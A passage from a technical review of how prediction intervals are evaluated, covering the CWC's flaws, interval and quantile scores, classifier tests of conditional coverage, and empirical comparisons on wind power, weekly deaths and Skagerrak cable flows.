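Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, give an example in which uninformative intervals have a better CWC than the correct ones. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so most are near one end or the other. The correct central 90% interval is 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC is its width, 0.966. A second forecaster gives the interval from 0 to 1 in 90% of cases and the single value 0.5 in the rest. These intervals also have 90%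 coverage, but their CWC is their mean width, 0.9, which is lower and therefore better.

The interval score, for which lower is better, ranks the two correctly. The correct interval averages 0.98. The second forecaster averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65, because the full range scores 1 and the single value averages 7.5.

In a real sample, observed coverage could fall slightly below 90% and trigger the CWC's penalty. With 1,000 cases, the second forecaster can make this unlikely by giving the full range 92% of the time, and the resulting CWC of 0.92 is still better than 0.966. An honest forecaster has no such margin, and even a perfectly reliable method falls below the threshold in about half of all large samples. If observed coverage is 89.9% instead of 90%, the CWC more than doubles, because the exponential term is already 1 at the threshold.

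Pinson and Tastu conclude that comparisons based on the CWC cannot show which intervals are better. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, but the counterexample follows directly from the formula. The interval score avoids the problem and does not require choosing an extra parameter such as η.

### Maximizing sharpness subject to reliability

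Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as possible, subject to reliability (which they call calibration). They illustrate the rule with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each time, a number μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. There are four forecasters:

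- The ideal forecaster knows μ and gives the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the distribution of all outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, which takes its name from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random from three flawed distributions. One is too high, one too low and one too wide.

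| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

Coverage is nearly the same for all four forecasters, and their probability integral transform histograms are nearly flat. The ideal forecaster ranks first on both width and score. Grouping by μ would also reveal the climatological forecaster's weakness, since its 90% interval covers 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 but only 63% when μ is 2.

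The theory behind the rule of maximizing sharpness subject to reliability is incomplete. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that following the rule is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, but they showed that the weaker kinds of reliability they defined are not enough. Tsyplakov's *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (2011) describes a critical response by Mitchell and Wallis and argues that neither side defined calibration generally enough.

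No real method is exactly reliable, so applying the rule strictly would mean rejecting intervals with 89.9% coverage however narrow they were. Pinson and colleagues check reliability first and then use a proper score to compare the methods that pass. A score alone doesn't show whether a method lost because of poor reliability or wide intervals.

The interval score is also designed for central intervals. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a skewed distribution on the range from 0 to 1, in which low values are the most likely. The shortest 75% interval runs from 0 to 0.13 and has an average interval score of 0.29. A second interval is wider, at 0.19, and covers only 70% of outcomes, but it has a better score of 0.26 because its bounds are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. Low wind power forecasts have distributions of a similar shape. Forecasters should therefore agree on the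 quantiles before comparing intervals. Askanazi and colleagues recommend forecasting whole distributions instead.

### Using a classifier to find coverage failures

Grouping becomes harder when coverage may depend on many inputs, such as wind direction, season and weather stability as well as predicted power. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, use a classifier, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event:

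1. Record whether each test interval was a hit or a miss.
2. Train the classifier on part of the test data to predict the probability of a hit from the inputs.
3. On the remaining data, compare the classifier's loss with that of always predicting the nominal coverage.

If conditional coverage is correct, no classifier can do better on average than the constant prediction. The reduction in loss relative to that constant therefore measures how far conditional coverage deviates from its target. Suppose coverage is 97% for half the forecasts and 83% for the other half. With squared error, always predicting 90% has an average loss of 0.0900, and a classifier that knows the two rates has 0.0851. The difference, 0.0049, is 0.07², the squared deviation from 90%. A different loss gives the average absolute deviation, 7 points. A weak classifier detects less of the deviation, so the expected result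 is a lower limit on the true value.

Braun and colleagues compared this measure with older ones on 1,500 simulated test cases. Each case had eight inputs, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. They tested constant-width intervals and perfect intervals, both with 90% nominal coverage.

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's estimate of the average deviation | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
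| Average deviation over clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The clusters mixed cases with high and low spread, so they missed almost all of the constant-width intervals' true average deviation of 9.8 points. Searching for the worst slab (the region between two parallel boundaries in the space of inputs) finds groups with poor coverage by chance, even when the intervals are perfect. But groups work well when there is only one input, so grouping by forecast level is a sound check for intervals that depend only on predicted power, as long as forecast level is the only condition of interest.

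Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier, but they average the distance between its predicted coverage and the nominal level. They report too little and too much coverage separately. In the example with 97% and 83%, each contributes 3.5 points. Random errors in the classifier's predictions add to this average even if the intervals are perfect, so it can overstate how far coverage is from the nominal level. They reduce these errors by recalibrating the classifier's probabilities and averaging over five random splits of the data.

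Group-based measures have the same upward bias. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) reports the difference between the highest and lowest coverage among ten clusters of about 750 cases each. If true coverage were exactly 90% in every cluster and cases were independent, each cluster's measured coverage would have a standard error of 1.1 points, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest would be about 3.4 points.

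*CREDO* (2026) uses a scaled interval score, which is a proper score, to check conditional coverage indirectly, because the score is best when the bounds equal the true quantiles for each set of inputs. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 10, the constant interval of ±12.8 points has an average interval score of 35.1, compared with 24.8 for the correct intervals of ±3.3 and ±16.4. But without the correct intervals for comparison, a score of 35.1 would not show that anything was wrong.

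With simulated data, coverage can be measured directly at each input. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) draws 1,000 outcomes for each test input and counts how many fall inside the interval. A real wind farm provides only one outcome per forecast. Braun and colleagues assume independent test cases and split them at random, which for hourly data causes the same problem as Kath and Ziel's random split. A classifier might learn which days had misses and detect a failure that won't recur. Splitting the record into whole weeks or months reduces this risk.

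## What tests of these intervals have found

In three tests on wind farms, intervals from classified past errors had close to nominal coverage on average. Only one of these tests checked coverage by forecast level, and coverage was much worse when measured that way. Two tests outside wind power compared such intervals with a wider range of alternatives.

### Five Irish wind farms

In 2004, Pinson and Kariniotakis tested the early version of their method on five Irish wind farms, using a neural network to forecast the farms' output up to 48 hours ahead. They trained the network on 6,600 hours of data, used another 1,000 hours to check it and kept a full year for the test. They built intervals with a nominal coverage of 85% from 12 days of past errors. They then narrowed the intervals whenever the weather-stability index was low.

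| Farm | Coverage before narrowing | Coverage after narrowing | Intervals narrowed | Average cut in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.87% | 82.93% | 65% | 11.3% |
| B | 82.38% | 80.31% | 67% | 8.9% |
| C | 81.05% | 80.53% | 69% | 7.3% |
| D | 83.60% | 82.16% | 64% | 7.3% |
| E | 84.29% | 82.85% | 64% | 8.2% |

Even before narrowing, coverage was below 85% at every farm, averaging 83.2%. If every ten correlated hours in the year's 8,760 count as one independent case, the standard error of observed coverage is about 1.2 percentage points. Chance could then easily explain the shortfall at farm A, but the shortfall at farm C is more than three standard errors.

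Twelve days of hourly forecasts provide 288 errors at each lead time. If these are equivalent to only about 29 independent errors, the rank formula implies that an 85% interval covers about 82% of outcomes on average, so the short error history alone could explain shortfalls of this size.

The classes did make the intervals respond to the forecast. In one stretch of 1,000 hours, the width of the six-hour-ahead interval ranged from 10% to 70% of capacity. But Pinson and Kariniotakis reported coverage only for the whole year, not for low and high forecasts separately. They also did not calculate an interval score, which would have shown whether the narrower intervals made up for the lost coverage.

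### Overall reliability at Klim

The full method, adapted resampling, had a larger test at Klim. Pinson and Kariniotakis applied it in 2010 to forecasts from three systems (Sipreólico, AWPPS and WPPT), all of which used the same weather forecasts. They kept 16,937 forecast series for the evaluation and used five power classes, 300 errors per class and 50 resamples. They did not disclose which results belonged to which system.

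For all three systems, the share of outcomes below each quantile was within 1.5 percentage points of its nominal proportion. The average absolute deviations were 0.50, 0.32 and 0.47 points. Time-adaptive quantile regression was tested only on the second system, where its average absolute deviation was 0.36 points. Pinson and Kariniotakis warn that such small differences may come from sampling and serial correlation.

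The intervals were slightly too narrow, because the quantiles below the median tended to be too high and those above it too low. If both bounds of a 90% interval were off in this way by the full 1.5 percentage points, the interval would cover 87% of outcomes. Pinson and Kariniotakis attribute this to the extra uncertainty of predicting new data, which past errors do not include. The limited number of errors could also be responsible. If 300 correlated errors are equivalent to 30 independent ones, the rank formula also gives about 87% coverage for a 90% interval.

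Adapted resampling and quantile regression had almost identical quantile scores at every lead time. The choice of point forecast mattered more, as one system gave the best intervals for the first few hours and another gave better ones at longer lead times. A forecaster with limited time would therefore gain more from improving the point forecast than from switching between these two interval methods.

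Adapted resampling was simpler to set up than quantile regression, which needed 18 separate models. But the 2010 evaluation pooled all forecast levels, so its good results apply only to marginal coverage, the average across those levels.

### Low forecasts at Klim

In a more demanding test in 2007, Pinson and colleagues compared adapted resampling with time-adaptive quantile regression on 14,685 series of WPPT forecasts. Both methods used predicted power as their only input, had a separate model for each lead time and stored 300 observations. The data came from the same farm and the same two years as the 2010 test, so the two studies are not independent evidence about the method.

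| | Adapted resampling | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between nominal and observed shares | 0.218 points | 0.082 points |
| Sum of the 18 quantile scores (0 is perfect) | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| Largest difference for forecasts of 1.5% to 4.5% of capacity | 16 points | 10 points |

Quantile regression does better in every row, but the first row is weak evidence because positive and negative differences cancel in the average. The scores differ by only about 1.5%. Neither method became less reliable at longer lead times. One hour ahead, the 90% intervals of both methods averaged 19% of capacity in width.

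The differences for low forecasts are much larger. Each of the ten forecast groups contained nearly 1,500 cases per lead time. Even if these count as only 150 independent cases, the standard error of the observed share below a 20% quantile is about 3.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. Pinson and colleagues describe the deviations of adapted resampling as very high throughout the lower half of the forecasts. The scale of their chart for forecasts below 1.48% of capacity extends to 40 points, so some gaps may be larger than 16 points.

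Classes of equal width suit these data poorly. Over half of all forecasts at Klim were in the lowest fifth of the power range. If the 2007 test used the same five classes as the 2010 paper, the errors from all these forecasts went into one class. Assuming forecasts are evenly spread within each of the ten groups, almost half of the errors in that class came from forecasts above 7.4% of capacity, where output can fall short by much more than 3 points.

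For a new forecast of 3%, every past error below −3 gives an output of zero. If just over 15% of the errors in the class are below −3, the 5%, 10% and 15% quantiles are all zero, and the differences are 5, 10 and 15 points. Quantile regression fits a curve that can change within the lowest fifth, so it doesn't have to treat a forecast of 3% like one of 18%.

Quantile regression, by contrast, placed the low quantiles too high. Pinson and colleagues counted only outcomes strictly below the quantile, which may have enlarged the errors of both methods. If the farm is often idle, a correct quantile of zero then looks too low, as explained earlier. A quantile of a few kilowatts is practically the same, but it can look too high because all the idle hours fall below it.

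Pinson and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that the low quantiles for these forecasts were off by only a small amount of power. The quantile scores support this, since the two methods scored very similarly on the low quantiles in this group despite the difference in reliability. The fault is therefore minor for someone who sells the farm's output, but it matters more to someone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate how often the farm will produce almost nothing.

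Quantile regression was more reliable in seven of the ten forecast groups. For forecasts between 38% and 53% of capacity, adapted resampling was more reliable and gave narrower intervals, but quantile regression still had a slightly better score.

Similarly, over all forecasts, the 50% intervals from adapted resampling were more reliable and narrower but scored worse. Average coverage and width can hide intervals that are too wide for some forecasts and too narrow for others, but the score penalizes them. Pinson and colleagues concluded that the intervals have to be evaluated separately at different forecast levels.

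### The missing Gaussian benchmark

None of these wind power tests compared the intervals with Gaussian ones. In 2010, Pinson and Kariniotakis left out all benchmarks that assume a shape for the error distribution. They wrote that Pinson's 2006 doctoral thesis had already discussed how adapted resampling outperformed Gaussian and beta distributions, but gave no figures.

The agreement between adapted resampling and quantile regression doesn't fill this gap, because neither method assumes a shape for the errors. The tests did include climatology as a benchmark, but it is easy to beat at short lead times because it ignores the forecast. A censored normal distribution whose standard deviation changes with the forecast level would be a more informative benchmark. It would handle the limits on output and the changing spread, so any remaining difference would show how much the shape of the errors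 matters.

The Gaussian distribution usually scored best on the US energy projections, but that test had at most 31 errors per lead time. Tests on forecasts of deaths and cable flows had more data, and their errors were clearly skewed or dependent on conditions.

### Weekly deaths in 23 countries

Demographers estimate how many deaths an epidemic has caused by forecasting the number that would have occurred without it and subtracting that from the actual number. The difference, called excess deaths, means little without an interval around the forecast. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* (Duerst and Schöley, 2024) tested three kinds of 95% interval on weekly deaths in 23 countries.

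One study of death forecasts split each country's record into overlapping seven-year series, fitted a trend and a seasonal pattern to the first five years of each, and forecast the next two. Five series supplied the past errors, from 2006 to early 2016, and two more supplied the test period, from January 2016 to December 2019. Each error was the logarithm of actual deaths divided by forecast deaths. The errors were skewed upwards and larger in winter, when influenza epidemics vary in severity, and to a lesser extent in summer, when heatwaves occur.

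Duerst and Schöley compared these intervals:

- The negative binomial interval, a common choice for counts, takes its spread from the model's fit. The relative spread stays the same all year.
- The skew-normal interval comes from past forecast errors. Duerst and Schöley fitted a skewed version of the normal distribution to them and let its spread and skew change smoothly over the year.
- The raw-quantile interval uses the quantiles of the past errors directly.

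| | Whole year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, negative binomial | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage, skew-normal | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Coverage, raw quantiles | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% |
| Interval score, negative binomial | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.376 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Interval score, skew-normal | 0.346 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.241 |
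| Interval score, raw quantiles | 0.398 | 0.534 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.260 |

The negative binomial interval has the best coverage over the whole year, but it misses 15% of winter weeks, three times the intended rate, and only 1% of autumn weeks. The skew-normal interval's coverage varies much less between seasons. Its interval score is 5% better over the year and 16% better in winter, but 8% worse in summer.

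The raw quantiles did worst over the whole year, which Duerst and Schöley think may be due to overfitting. This is plausible because five series of two years provide only ten errors per country for each calendar week. The range of ten errors covers 9/11, or 82%, of new ones, and covering 95% takes 39 errors. If the quantiles varied from week to week, they were therefore based on far too few errors, and the skew-normal fit had the advantage of using errors from neighbouring weeks. The winning method took its errors from past forecasts, but it relied on an assumed distribution shape to use them well.

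The negative binomial interval was also a weak benchmark, since it could not vary with the season and its spread was estimated from the fitting period instead of real forecasts. The test does not show how a negative binomial distribution with a seasonal spread would have performed. Although 23 countries provide thousands of weekly outcomes, influenza often affects many European countries in the same winter, so the winter results depend on only about four influenza seasons.

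The choice of interval changes the conclusions about excess deaths. With the negative binomial interval, the threshold for unusual excess deaths is 8 to 12% in most countries at any time of year. With the skew-normal interval, it rises to as much as 16% in some seasons, and higher in small populations such as Scotland's and Luxembourg's. In France, the negative binomial interval implies the same risk in winter and spring, but with the skew-normal interval, the probability that deaths exceed the forecast by at least 10% in a normal week peaks at 20% in winter and is close to zero in spring.

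### Balancing flows between Norway and Denmark

Statnett, Norway's grid operator, published a comparison of ten interval methods in March 2026. It tested them on forecasts of how much electricity would flow through the Skagerrak cables to Denmark because of trade in balancing power, which grid operators buy at short notice to keep supply equal to demand. Statnett's software uses the forecast and its interval to plan for overloaded lines.

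As with wind power, limits affect how the errors are distributed. The operators must be able to return the flow to its planned level within ten minutes, and the flow can change by at most 30 megawatts per minute. The flow from balancing trade therefore often has a limit of 300 megawatts. If the cables are already full in one direction, the limit in that direction is zero.

Statnett made the point forecasts with gradient-boosted trees and tested 80% intervals on about 5,600 quarter-hours, or 58 days. The table lists the methods from best to worst interval score.

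| Method | Average width (MW) | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression with boosted trees | 151 | 80% | 218 |
| The same, with conformal correction | 155 | 81% | 218 |
| Conformal, errors scaled by predicted size | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| Conformal, absolute errors in one pool | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Held-out errors in one pool | 175 | 80% | 301 |
| Held-out errors sorted by forecast level | 153 | 78% | 301 |
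| Errors from the training data | 146 | 74% | 307 |
| Bayesian neural network, skewed errors | 180 | 76% | 308 |
| Bayesian neural network, Gaussian errors | 220 | 80% | 318 |
| Latest 20 errors | 148 | 56% | 413 |

Intervals built from training errors covered 74% of outcomes and those built from held-out errors covered 80%, which confirms that errors should come from data the model has not seen. Intervals built from the latest 20 errors covered only 56%. If the errors were exchangeable, 20 of them would give an 80% interval an average coverage of roughly 75%. Coverage was lower because conditions on the cable can change within a quarter of an hour, while the 20 errors span five hours. In one example, the forecast became almost perfect at about 06:30, but the interval did not narrow until about 11:30.

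Sorting the errors by forecast level made the intervals 13% narrower than using a single pool but did not improve the score. The forecast level was probably the wrong variable to sort by. A forecast near zero can mean that the cables have no spare capacity, so the error will be tiny, or that prices on both sides are similar and the flow could go either way, so the error may be large. Sorting by level puts both kinds of error in the same class. Gradual class edges, as in adapted resampling, would not have separated them either. Statnett's plot of errors against the range of possible flows showed a clear relationship, so sorting by that range might have worked better, but the comparison did not include it.

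Quantile regression could use all the inputs, including the limits on the flow. Its intervals had almost the same average width as those from sorted errors, 151 against 153 megawatts, and similar coverage, but a smaller penalty for misses, 67 against 148. Each megawatt outside an 80% interval adds 10 points to the penalty, so the flow was on average about 34 megawatts outside the interval when quantile regression missed, and about 67 when sorted errors did. As in the river comparisons, the methods differed in their inputs as well as in how they used them, so the result does not show that quantile regression would do better than error classes with the same inputs.

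The conformal correction widened the quantile regression intervals by about 4 megawatts in total and moved coverage from 80.2% to 81.3%. Coverage was already adequate without it, and the score barely changed. Scaling the errors by their predicted size helped because it let the interval width vary with the inputs. But these intervals were still symmetric, and they included impossible flows when the forecast was close to a limit.

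As a benchmark, an interval that runs from the lower flow limit to the upper one has 100% coverage, an average width of 304 megawatts and a score of 304, which is almost as good as the score from one pool of past errors. Cutting the quantile regression intervals off at the limits lowered their score from 218 to 214 with no loss of coverage, because the flow can never be outside the limits.

The Gaussian neural network scored worse than a single pool of past errors, 318 against 301, but this is not a fair test of the Gaussian shape. The network made its own point forecasts, with an average absolute error of 67 megawatts, compared with about 49 for the boosted trees. It also used the same spread for every forecast. Letting the spread and skew vary with the inputs improved the score only to 308, and the point forecasts remained about as poor. A fair test would add Gaussian intervals with a spread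 that depends on the inputs to the boosted trees' forecasts, but Statnett's comparison has no such method.
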